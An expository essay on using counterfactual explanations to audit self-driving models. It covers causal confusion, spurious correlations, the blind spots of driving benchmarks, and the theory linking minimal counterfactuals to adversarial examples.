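# Counterfactual explanations for auditing driving models

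## Correct decisions made for the wrong reason

A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's input would have to differ for the model to decide differently. If software refuses a loan, for example, the explanation might be that it would have approved the same applicant with a higher salary. Researchers in autonomous driving use these explanations largely to look for hidden faults in driving models, which are trained to turn camera images, other sensor data or a description of the scene into a driving decision or a planned path. A driving model may stop at a red light because the light is red, or because the car in front is braking. As long as the two occur together, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one made it stop.

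Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, lists reasons for explaining them: the stakes are high, nobody can test every situation, and a model's training objective differs from what people want it to do on the road.

### Driving models and how they learn

Conventional self-driving systems split the task into perception (finding the road and the objects on it), localisation (working out where the car is), planning and control (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*). Engineers can inspect what passes from one stage to the next. But errors in perception carry through to the later stages, and hand-written rules cope badly with rare scenes, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Over the past decade the field has therefore moved towards end-to-end models,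 in which one network maps sensor data to driving. Companies such as Wayve already run them on public streets (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*). Some of these networks also output a map of occupied space or a forecast of other cars' movements, but these outputs give little insight into how the network produces its path.

The simplest driving model in this research is the action classifier, which answers yes or no to questions such as "can the car move forward?" *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that give four such answers, for moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Each answer concerns what the situation permits, so "can stop" and "can move forward" may both be true of one scene. A planner instead outputs the path that the car should follow over the next few seconds, often as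 a series of points on the ground. A vision-language-action model is a planner built on a language model that takes images as input. It can also take an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection" and may write out its reasoning.

Planners learn mostly by imitating recorded human drivers. Developers adjust the model until its output for each recorded scene is close to what the driver did. The recording contains the scene and the driver's action but not the driver's reason, so any feature that regularly accompanies braking helps predict braking. Researchers call the resulting error causal confusion. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the classic case, in which the camera image includes the dashboard and the model learns to brake whenever the brake indicator is already on. Driving benchmarks can miss real failures of this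 kind, and *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes the problem as still open for end-to-end driving.

### Spurious correlations

Causal confusion is one form of a wider problem in machine learning, that of models relying on spurious correlations. In a spurious correlation, a cue is linked to the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it. A common example, which Bell and Wang (2024) discuss in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, is a model that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model that relies on the colour of the ground can do well on them but fail on a cow standing on sand. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as taking a shortcut in place of the intended solution. An older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that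 seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people around it.

In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attribute models' reliance on shortcuts to the fact that ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. If a cue accompanies the right answer in almost every example, relying on it adds very little to that average. If the cue is also easier to learn than the real reason, training tends to favour it. They contrast the average error with the worst-group error, which is the highest error in any group when examples are grouped by both right answer and cue. A model can have a very low average error and a very high worst-group error if the group it fails on is small.

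### A worked example

Suppose developers test an action classifier that chooses between "go" and "stop" on 1,000 camera images. In 500 images, the traffic light is green and the road is clear. In the other 500, the light is red, and in 480 of these a car ahead is braking. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common because a car approaching a red light often has another car in front of it.

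One hypothetical model uses only brake lights, outputting "stop" if it detects any and "go" if it detects none. A second model uses only the traffic light.

| Frames | First test | Second test | Model that reads brake lights | Model that reads the traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, clear road | 500 | 500 | go (right) | go (right) |
| Red light, car braking ahead | 480 | 250 | stop (right) | stop (right) |
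| Red light, first in line | 20 | 250 | go (wrong) | stop (right) |
| Accuracy, first test | | | 98% | 100% |
| Accuracy, second test | | | 75% | 100% |

On the first test, the brake-light model fails only on the 20 frames in which the car is first in line, so it scores 98%. Its worst-group error is 100% because it gets all 20 wrong. In the second test, the car is first in line in half of the red frames, and the same model scores 75%. The score depends as much on how often one cue appears without the other in the test frames as it does on the model.

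A different check needs only one frame, which can be any that shows a red light and a braking car. Erasing the glow of the brake lights while leaving the traffic light red changes the brake-light model's output from "stop" to "go" but does not change the other model's output. This difference cannot be detected from the 98% score alone, because a sound model with a few random errors might score the same.

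The second model's perfect score is also somewhat suspect, because neither test contains a frame with a green light and a braking car ahead. If the light is changed to green in a red-light frame with a braking car, this model outputs "go" and would drive towards the car in front. An audit can find this failure because it tests which features of a scene the model's decision depends on, including in combinations missing from the scenes used to measure accuracy.

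### What makes a change an explanation

The frame with the erased brake lights is a counterfactual explanation of the brake-light model's decision to stop. The original frame, which led to that decision, is called the query. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) requires the change between the two frames to be minimal and meaningful.

A minimal counterfactual stays as close as possible to the query. Mathematically, it is the solution to a search for a nearby input that produces a different decision. If an editor removed the brake lights, repainted the road and turned the afternoon into night, an auditor could not tell which change had flipped the decision. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), each counterfactual should ideally change a single concept, and each query should have several counterfactuals that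 together reveal all the features the model uses.

A change is meaningful if a person can see it and put it into words. Without this condition, a search for the smallest change to an image that flips the model's decision usually ends in an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that people see no difference. An adversarial example shows that a model is fragile, but an auditor cannot learn from it whether the traffic light or the brake lights mattered.

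The method works because an auditor can run a model twice. Nobody can directly observe whether a human driver would have stopped if the car ahead had not braked, because the moment has passed. With a model, as *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out, one can change the input and observe the output. The comparison isolates the effect of that change only if everything else stays fixed. Gagvani and colleagues, who edited traffic lights and stop signs in camera images, therefore gave their planner the same record of past motion and the same intended route with both versions of each image.

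A counterfactual explanation is local because it concerns one decision, whereas a global explanation describes how a model behaves in general. A single counterfactual also does not list every change that could have flipped the decision. Jacob and colleagues observe that in a street scene, the decision might flip if the traffic light, the road markings or the visibility changed, or if a pedestrian were added.

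An edit that doesn't flip the decision is harder to interpret. A third model might stop if the traffic light is red or if a car ahead is braking. When a frame shows both, erasing the brake lights or turning the traffic light green doesn't change the decision, because the remaining cue is enough to make the model stop. An auditor who tried only these two edits separately might conclude that the model used neither cue, but making both at once changes the decision to "go".

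### Saliency maps

A saliency map, the older and more common way to explain a decision about an image, highlights the regions that influenced the output most. For the brake-light model, a good map would mark the rear of the car ahead, which would already be a useful warning.

A saliency map marks a location, but decisions often depend on what is there. Suppose one model stops because the traffic light is red, while another stops at any traffic light that appears large and near in the image. The maps for both models mark the traffic light. If the light is recoloured green, the first model outputs "go" and the second still outputs "stop". Jacob and colleagues use the colour of the light to make this point, and Zemni and colleagues add the example of a pedestrian, where it matters whether the person's body faces towards the car or away from it. Zemni and colleagues also cite a more basic defect,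 which is that some saliency methods produce much the same map whatever the model has learned, in effect tracing the edges of objects.

Zablocki calls an explanation faithful if it reports what actually drives the model's output. He rates counterfactual explanations as faithful, but not saliency maps or driving models that explain themselves in words. This rating is a judgement, not a measurement, and Zablocki co-authored both *STEEX* and *OCTET*. It still has a solid basis, because the model was observed to give one output for the first image and another for the second. The reason for the change is less certain when the editing tool altered more than intended, for example by darkening the road along with the brake lights. Saliency maps are easy to compute, whereas a counterfactual needs a second, believable image.

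### Reliance on a cue, and whether it is wrong

Every audit of this kind involves judging both that the model relies on a certain cue and that it should not.

Tests can show whether a suspected cause is the real one better than watching the car can. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) ran a planner on a real car on closed courses, with an added layer that displayed which type of scene the planner was responding to. At one spot the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped there. The display had shown "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Removing the cone refuted the driver's guess but did not show what in the scene resembled a stopped vehicle.

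The same car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, even though the display gave the concept "close to cyclist" a probability below 1% throughout. Later analysis found that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. The car stopped only because separate built-in safety rules overrode the planner, so a pass-or-fail record would have shown every run as a pass.

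The second judgement requires knowledge of driving, because the same edit can cause the same flip at a red light, where it reveals an error, and at a green light, where it doesn't. A driving model should slow down for brake lights, but the brake-light model is wrong to treat their absence as permission to go at a red light. If the query had shown a green light and a braking car, erasing the brake lights would turn "stop" into "go" even in a sound model.

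Researchers do not agree on what makes it wrong for a model to rely on a correlation. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 used a formal causal definition. Most used looser standards, often more than one. The objections were that the correlation fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or would not be used by a human (53). These standards can conflict, and whether a cue meets the human standard can depend on the situation. A driver stuck behind a lorry that hides the traffic light uses the lorry's brake lights as a cue, but a driver at the front of the queue would not.

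Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, try to set a standard for what should influence a planner without using its training data. They measure reliance by deleting one object from the planner's internal representation of the scene and recording how far the planned path moves. They then use the object's position, speed and type to compute how plausibly it could affect the car. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the core of their score is reliance multiplied by one minus plausibility, so an object scores high only if the planner depends on it heavily and it is physically unlikely to affect the car. Plausibility can't be estimated from the training data because if drivers in every recording happened to slow down near a certain kind of building, the planner would depend on that building as strongly and steadily as on a real hazard. On a test set in which the researchers had fixed which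 objects should matter, the score reached an F1 of 0.92, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses, compared with 0.50 for the best rival that also needed no retraining.

Geometry is only part of what a driver knows, though. The plausibility formula gives higher scores to objects that lie in the car's path or are about to collide with it. A roadside traffic light meets neither condition, so the formula, taken literally, would give it a plausibility of zero. The light matters because of a traffic rule, and an auditor has to add that rule to the test.

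## What driving benchmarks cannot show

The brake-light model scored 98% on a test that a developer could have built in good faith. Real driving models have also scored well while relying on a wrong cue, which researchers later identified in several cases. Understanding why these models scored well requires knowing what the scores measure.

### How researchers score driving models

The usual measure for an action classifier is accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly. For planners, the most common measure is the distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path, averaged over the next few seconds. Another is the collision rate, the share of plans that would run into another road user if everyone else moved as they did in the recording. Both planner measures are open-loop, meaning the model never drives the car. Whatever it plans, the next image is the one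 that the human driver's car recorded.

In a closed-loop test, the model drives the car, usually in a simulator, and its actions determine what it sees next. Much of this work uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and reports a driving score. The score for each route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction, and the driving score is the average over all routes. The Bench2Drive benchmark, for example, uses factors of 0.70 for running a red light and 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. A car that finishes its route but runs one red light and hits one vehicle scores 100 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 42.

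Closed-loop tests are closer to real driving, but they take hours per model, and the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, according to Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Simulated streets and drivers also differ from real ones. Open-loop tests on real recordings therefore remain popular.

### Models that do worse with more information

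The dashboard example, in which a model learns to brake whenever the brake indicator is on, is an illustration from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Their experiments used simple control tasks and Atari games such as Pong. They trained pairs of models on the same demonstrations, but for one model in each pair they added a number to the corner of the game screen that encoded the player's previous action.

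That number is the misleading cue because a player's action often stays the same from one moment to the next, so copying the last action predicts the next one well. Models with and without the number made almost no errors on demonstrations held back from training, and in Pong the model with the number had the lower error. But when the models had to play for themselves, the one with the number did worse. It needed many more demonstrations to catch up in some tasks and never caught up in others.

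The held-out demonstrations could not reveal the problem because they came from the same expert, whose last action predicted the next one as well as it did in the training data. When the model plays, the number shows its own last action, so if it copies that action, it will repeat its mistakes.

De Haan and colleagues also reprint a driving result from an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V. Researchers trained one model with a record of the car's past positions and one without. The model with the record was better at predicting driving withheld from training (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but when driving it averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. This fits the same explanation, although a record of past positions contains more than the previous action, so the comparison isolates the cue less cleanly than the games do. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral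 Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later named this form of causal confusion the copycat problem.

To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then let it play with different inputs switched off and used the game scores to choose which inputs to keep. In Pong, this kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number.

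### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a related fault in a model they tested in CARLA. The model received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. In the training data, a stopped car, for instance at a red light, almost always stays still in the next moment. A model can therefore learn not to accelerate when its speed is zero, so the car has trouble starting again after it stops. The paper calls this the inertia problem.

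The closed-loop benchmark NoCrash exposed inertia, in which a stopped car fails to start moving again. A trip succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time without a collision. A failed trip counted as inertia if the car had stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such trips grew with more training data. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic, a model trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips, while one trained on 100 hours completed only 55%. Timeouts rose from 4% to 42%, though some may have had other causes. In the town where both models had trained, they completed 97% and 96% of their trips, so a test there would have shown almost no difference.

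The fault would barely affect the score on an open-loop test, because the model is wrong only in the few frames when the human driver pulls away. A moment later the recorded car is moving, so the speed input is no longer zero and the model's predictions are fine again.

Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual signs of whether the car should be moving. On the empty roads of the unfamiliar town, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90%, but some cars still got stuck.

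A driving model can score well on NoCrash while running red lights, because the benchmark does not end a trip when the car runs one. The 10-hour model had a 97% success rate on the empty roads of its training town but crossed 47% of the traffic lights there on red. The success rate does not reflect these violations, which were reported separately.

### Steering by the route markers

By 2023, the best models on CARLA were surprisingly reliable at following long routes. Imitation learners normally drift because small steering errors add up until the car is in a position the training data do not cover. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) asked in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* why these models recovered from such drift.

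The models' performance depended on how they received their route. The CARLA simulator supplies it as a list of target points, spaced about 30 metres apart, each in the centre of the correct lane. Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of the TransFuser planner with target points and another with plain commands such as "turn right". The first completed 84% of its routes on average and the second 56%. When they then forced the car out of its lane, models trained with target points planned paths straight towards the nearest one.

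Steering toward a nearby target point brings the car back to the middle of the lane. When the point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and drives into the oncoming lane. The driving score did little to reveal this problem because steering toward target points raised the score on most of the route. Target points are always accurate in the simulator but may not be on maps of real roads. Jaeger and colleagues reduced the corner-cutting by changing how the network passes on the spatial layout of the scene. With that change and extra training images taken from shifted camera positions, collisions with static objects such as poles fell from 1.04 to 0.10 per kilometre.

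The researchers also found a fault that looks like good driving. The simulated expert in their training data drove at one of four speeds, 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h, but TransFuser produced every speed in between. It plans a single set of future positions, so when it is uncertain whether to continue or stop, it outputs an average. For example, it slows down as it approaches a green light. This is a by-product of the output format, though an observer might take it for caution about the light turning red. Averaging also reduces collisions. A revised model hit 1.25 vehicles per kilometre when it always used the most likely speed, compared with 0.83 when it averaged the possible speeds, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

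### Planning without looking

Researchers have used nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, to compare planners by path error and collision rate. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) followed up an earlier finding that a very simple network could match the best planners on nuScenes. Their version, Ego-MLP, has no cameras and receives only the car's speed, acceleration, heading angle and navigation command. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two prominent planners that use cameras as well as this information, and then tampered with VAD's inputs.

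| Planner | Path error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Always straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD with speed input set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

Ego-MLP had the lowest path error. Blanking VAD's cameras left it unable to detect any objects, yet its path error rose by only 9 centimetres. Changing VAD's speed input moved its planned path by metres.

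A planner should be sensitive to the car's speed, since a car moving at 10 metres per second will be about 10 metres further on after one second whatever the planner decides. Li and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a safety risk, but it is more worrying that the cameras mattered so little on average. Still, the rise in collisions from 0.33% to 0.54% suggests that VAD did need them in some scenes.

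The scores did not reveal this because 73.9% of the nuScenes data show the car driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is nearly always close to what the human driver did. The collision rate did not reveal it either, so Li and colleagues also measured how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. Ego-MLP did worse on that measure than both UniAD and VAD.

A model can score well on the new curb measure without driving well. VAD with its speed set to zero gets the best curb score in the table, because a car that hardly moves cannot leave the road. The same is true of the older collision measure. UniAD has an optional step that adjusts its path to avoid other road users. In Li and colleagues' tests, this step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the curb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

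*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* cites results showing that driving models built on vision-language models can do well on benchmarks without using the images, as older planners can.

### How benchmarks changed

Newer benchmarks address several of these weaknesses. *NAVSIM* (2024) still uses real recordings but no longer rewards a plan for matching the human's path. The planner sees the scene once and plans four seconds of driving. A simple simulation then moves the car along the plan while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The score combines five results, each between 0 and 1:

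score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

A plan that causes a collision or leaves the road can lose its whole score, while a safe and comfortable plan that makes no progress would still receive 7/12, or 0.58, under the formula. The first version of the benchmark also has no term for traffic lights, so a planner that runs a red light without hitting anything loses no points directly. The second version added a traffic-light term, along with terms for driving direction and lane keeping, as the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes.

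The second version also uses pseudo-simulation, a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. After making its first plan, the planner receives synthetic images of what the car might see next and plans again. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), scores from these two four-second stages correlated strongly with scores from eight seconds of closed-loop simulation.

Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop. It has 220 short routes in CARLA covering 44 kinds of situation, and the other vehicles react to what the car does. Its images look like those of a computer game, which newer simulators avoid by reconstructing real streets from camera recordings. One of these is NVIDIA's AlpaSim. In *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), NVIDIA explains that it built a competition around the simulator because a small planning error can change what the car sees and how much danger it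 is in afterwards.

### The gap that remains

Researchers still disagree about how well the newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues gathered published results for planners that had been tested both open-loop and closed-loop. Path error was a poor predictor, as UniAD had the lowest path error of seven planners but the second-lowest driving score. NAVSIM's score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive's driving score, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This figure rests on eight planners that also differ in sensors, training data and size. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts a commercial driver-assistance model to AlpaSim, argues that NAVSIM scores have come close to human level but reflect closed-loop ability only weakly.

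Even when scores on the two benchmarks are highly correlated, individual planners can rank differently. SafeDrive had the best results of the eight planners for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, because Bench2Drive penalises driving too slowly. But they also say their scores come from a version of the test that reports slow driving separately, so this can explain at most part of the drop. The reason for SafeDrive's lower closed-loop ranking remains uncertain.

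In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate two causes of the gap. The first is that a simulator's images look different from the training images. When they changed only the style of the images, planning became much worse, but correcting the network's internal representation of the scene recovered most of the loss. They consider the second cause more serious. Training rewards a planner for a complete plan of several seconds in a world that does not react, whereas on the road the car carries out only the beginning of each plan before making a new one. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results fell sharply once the simulation ran longer than the planning horizon. *NAVSIM* contains a milder sign of the same effect, since its scores agreed better with 4-second closed-loop tests than with 15-second ones.

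Neither of these causes is a spurious correlation, so a poor closed-loop result does not by itself show that a model relies on the wrong cue. Researchers disagree about how much causal confusion contributes to such results. De Haan and colleagues argue that imitation learners often fail in new situations because they rely on cues that no longer hold there. A rival explanation is that the model's errors take the car into situations the model has never seen, where even a model with sensible habits may fail. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites one earlier paper that rejects the idea of causal confusion on these grounds. The 2026 paper describes the problem as unsolved, whatever it is called, because each known fix either has worked for one kind of case or requires an expert to correct the model as it drives, which is expensive.

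### Can better tests replace explanations?

One could conclude from this history that the field needs better tests, not explanations. Closed-loop driving in an unfamiliar town revealed the inertia problem, and a new measure showed that Ego-MLP leaves the road more often than its rivals. Neither finding required a counterfactual image. A good score is also enough for many decisions. A developer choosing between Codevilla and colleagues' 10-hour and 100-hour models for use in a new town should take the 10-hour model, whatever the reason for the 100-hour model's failures.

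A test exposes a shortcut only if it includes situations in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and its designers may not know which situations those are. For example, adding more CARLA routes with perfectly placed target points would have kept rewarding models for steering towards those points. Different habits can also produce the same score. A planner may keep clear of a pedestrian because it has detected one or because it always plans short paths. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and reports that leaderboard rank did not predict how six planners behaved near pedestrians.

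In most of these cases, researchers identified the cue by making a controlled change. De Haan and colleagues added a number to the screen, Jaeger and colleagues replaced the target points with commands, and Li and colleagues blanked the cameras and altered the speed. They needed scores to measure the effect, but they could learn about the cue from those scores only because they knew what they had changed.

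The evidence for the inertia problem is weaker in this respect. Codevilla and colleagues showed that cars got stuck and that a change to the training helped, but they did not report altering the speed input of a stuck car. A simple test would be to take a moment when the car is standing at a green light with a clear road, keep the image unchanged and raise the speed input from zero to 10 km/h. If the model then pressed the throttle, the zero speed input had been keeping the car stopped. This test is simple because speed is a single number, which anyone with access to the model can change on its own. Changing a brake light or a pedestrian without altering the rest of the scene is much harder, because each is spread over many pixels.

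## The theory of finding the smallest change that flips a decision

An auditor who suspects that brake lights caused a decision can erase them and run the model again. An auditor who doesn't know which feature to test needs a procedure that searches for a change that flips the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the standard procedure in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They were writing about decisions such as loan refusals, and wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or learn what to change next time, without having to follow the workings of a model with millions of internal variables.

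The idea is older than machine learning. The philosopher David Lewis held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) recounts that Lewis admitted the vague notion of closeness was the weak point of his account. A computer search needs an exact formula for closeness, and the choice of formula can determine which cue appears in the explanation.

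### The objective

Training a network means keeping the data fixed and adjusting the network's weights until its outputs are close to the right answers. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the query, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the auditor wants to reach. The squared term measures how far the model's output is from y′, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the changed input and the query. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much reaching y′ matters relative to staying close to x. Jacob and colleagues put the weight on the distance instead, which makes no real difference because only the balance between the two terms matters.

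Take a model that judges a scene by two cues, the redness of the traffic light and the brightness of the brake lights ahead, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It outputs "stop" when the score

redness + 4 × brightness − 2

is above 0, and "go" otherwise. In the query both cues are at 1, so the score is 3 and the model stops. The model is dangerous, because a red light with no car ahead scores −1 and produces "go". An auditor who sees only the query and the decision doesn't know this yet.

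Suppose the target is a score of 0 and the distance is the sum of the squared changes. With λ at 0.1, the best x′ has a score of 1.11. The score falls to 0.17 with λ at 1 and to 0.02 with λ at 10. All three scores are above 0, so the model still outputs "stop". Wachter and colleagues increase λ and solve the problem again until the output is close enough to the target. An auditor who needs the decision to flip can set the target slightly below 0.

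For a real network, the search proceeds in small steps. Each step calculates how a slight change in each input value would affect the score, then adjusts all the values accordingly. This requires access to the network's internals. For an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs, Freiesleben points to evolutionary algorithms, which try many variations and keep the most successful. A search can also stop at a change that is smaller than all similar ones but not the smallest overall. Wachter and colleagues start from several random inputs and keep the best result. They suggest using the other results as additional explanations.

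### Distance measures

The table shows what different measures of distance do to the same model and the same query.

| How the change is chosen | Redness | Brightness | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (the query) | 1 | 1 | 3 | stop |
| Smallest straight-line distance | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0 | go |
| Smallest sum of changes | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | go |
| Smallest weighted sum of changes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | go |
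| Redness turned off, nothing else | 0 | 1 | 2 | stop |

Straight-line distance is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The square of a small number is tiny, so removing a little redness adds almost nothing to the distance. The smallest change by this measure therefore spreads over both cues in proportion to their weights in the model, lowering redness by 0.18 and brightness by 0.71. The plain sum of the changes, called the L1 norm, counts every 0.01 of either cue equally, but 0.01 of brightness lowers the score four times as much. The smallest change by the L1 norm therefore lowers brightness alone, by 0.75. Minimizing the L1 norm tends to leave most values unchanged, which makes the result easier to put into words.

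Wachter and colleagues recommend the sum of changes, but with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of its values from their own median. A change of a given size then counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Suppose that this deviation is 0.4 for redness and 0.05 for brightness in the training scenes. Lowering brightness by 0.75 now gives a total of 0.75 / 0.05 = 15. Turning the redness off completely and lowering brightness by 0.5 gives 1 / 0.4 + 0.5 / 0.05 = 12.5, so this becomes the nearest counterfactual. A reader might well attribute the decision to the traffic light, although turning off the redness alone never flips it.

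That calculation also required redness to be at least 0. Without this limit, the search would have found an even smaller change, leaving brightness as it was and setting redness to a meaningless −2. Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 until they restricted it to the two valid codes.

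The counterfactuals also depended on the features' units. For one student with an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grades run over a much narrower range than exam scores, so an absurd change in grades counts as small unless the distance is adjusted for this. When the researchers adjusted for the spread of each feature, the same student's counterfactual had a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

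No formula is correct for every purpose, so Wachter and colleagues leave the choice to the needs of each case. They note that a slightly larger change to something relevant may be more helpful than the nearest change. For a loan applicant, a relevant feature is usually one the applicant can alter. A safety auditor has no reason to prefer alterable features, and cares more about whether a cue should have affected the decision at all.

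### Why a search over pixels finds noise

Each input to the two-cue model is a named quantity, whereas a camera image consists of pixel values. The same search over pixels usually returns an adversarial example.

In an invented example, the query image has 100,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the model gives it a score of 3. The score is a weighted sum in which every pixel has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.003 in whichever direction lowers the score brings it to 0, because 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.003 = 3, and this change is too small to see. Darkening 1,000 brake-light pixels by 0.3 each would be visible, and would lower the score just as much if their weights are all positive. The straight-line length of the invisible change is 0.95, against 9.5 for the visible one, so a search for the shortest change returns the invisible one.

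The plain sum is 300 for both the faint noise and the brake lights. Using this sum as the distance removes the noise's advantage, but it doesn't favor the brake lights either, because changing any scattered set of pixels with the same weights would work equally well.

Real networks are not weighted sums, and researchers disagree about why they have adversarial examples. Freiesleben describes several explanations, including the nearly linear behaviour that the example illustrates and the presence of regions in the input space that training data hardly cover. Freiesleben builds on the second. Training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel combinations, and images that require different decisions lie far apart in it. The model must still assign one of a few decisions to every point in between, so the nearest input with a different decision is likely to be unlike anything in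 the training data, where the model's output is unreliable.

Another theory is that adversarial changes exploit patterns that help predict the right answer but that people cannot perceive. If this is correct, an adversarial example is accurate evidence of what the model relies on, but auditors cannot interpret it.

### Whether adversarial examples are a different thing

Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they see two differences in practice. Attack methods mostly use distance measures that spread tiny changes over many values, and the resulting images lie slightly outside the space of real images.

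Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples neither in how sparse and visible the change is nor in whether the image could occur in the real world. They cite experiments in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network misclassify an image. Such a change is as sparse as possible and people can see it, but it explains nothing. Other researchers have printed adversarial images, photographed them with cheap cameras and still fooled the classifier, so these images can occur in the real world.

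They think the two searches are mathematically the same but differ in what the changed numbers mean to a person. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because people know what income is, while the redness of one pixel has no comparable meaning. They conclude that explaining image models requires meaningful units, which may have to be found inside the network. An explanation might then be that the model would have labelled a building as a car if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They add that neurons with such a clear meaning seem to be the exception.

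Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ by definition. An adversarial example must make the model give a wrong answer, whereas a counterfactual may lead to a right or a wrong one. If a model were always right, one could still find the nearest image that changes its decision, such as a handwritten 3 altered until it really is a 9, but the model would have no adversarial examples. Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual must be as close to the original input as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. Against Browne and Swift, he points out that researchers have built attacks on tables of named features and have produced readable counterfactuals for images.

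*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives the most direct evidence that the methods overlap. It proves that for a model whose score is a weighted sum, Wachter and colleagues' method and two well-known attacks give the same answer under suitable settings. The two-cue model can be used to check this for one of the attacks, DeepFool, which changes each cue by the score divided by the sum of the squared weights, times that cue's weight. With a score of 3 and weights of 1 and 4, DeepFool lowers redness by 3/17 × 1 = 0.18 and brightness by 3/17 × 4 = 0.71. This is the smallest straight-line change in the table.

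Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared methods on data about people's incomes and about defendants released on bail. They ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then computed the correlation between an attack's ranking and a counterfactual method's, where 1 means identical rankings. The average correlations were 0.90 to 1.00 when both methods searched the features directly or both used a generator, and 0.63 to 0.86 when the methods were of different types. The experiments used no images, so they show that the methods agree on named features but not whether they agree on pixels.

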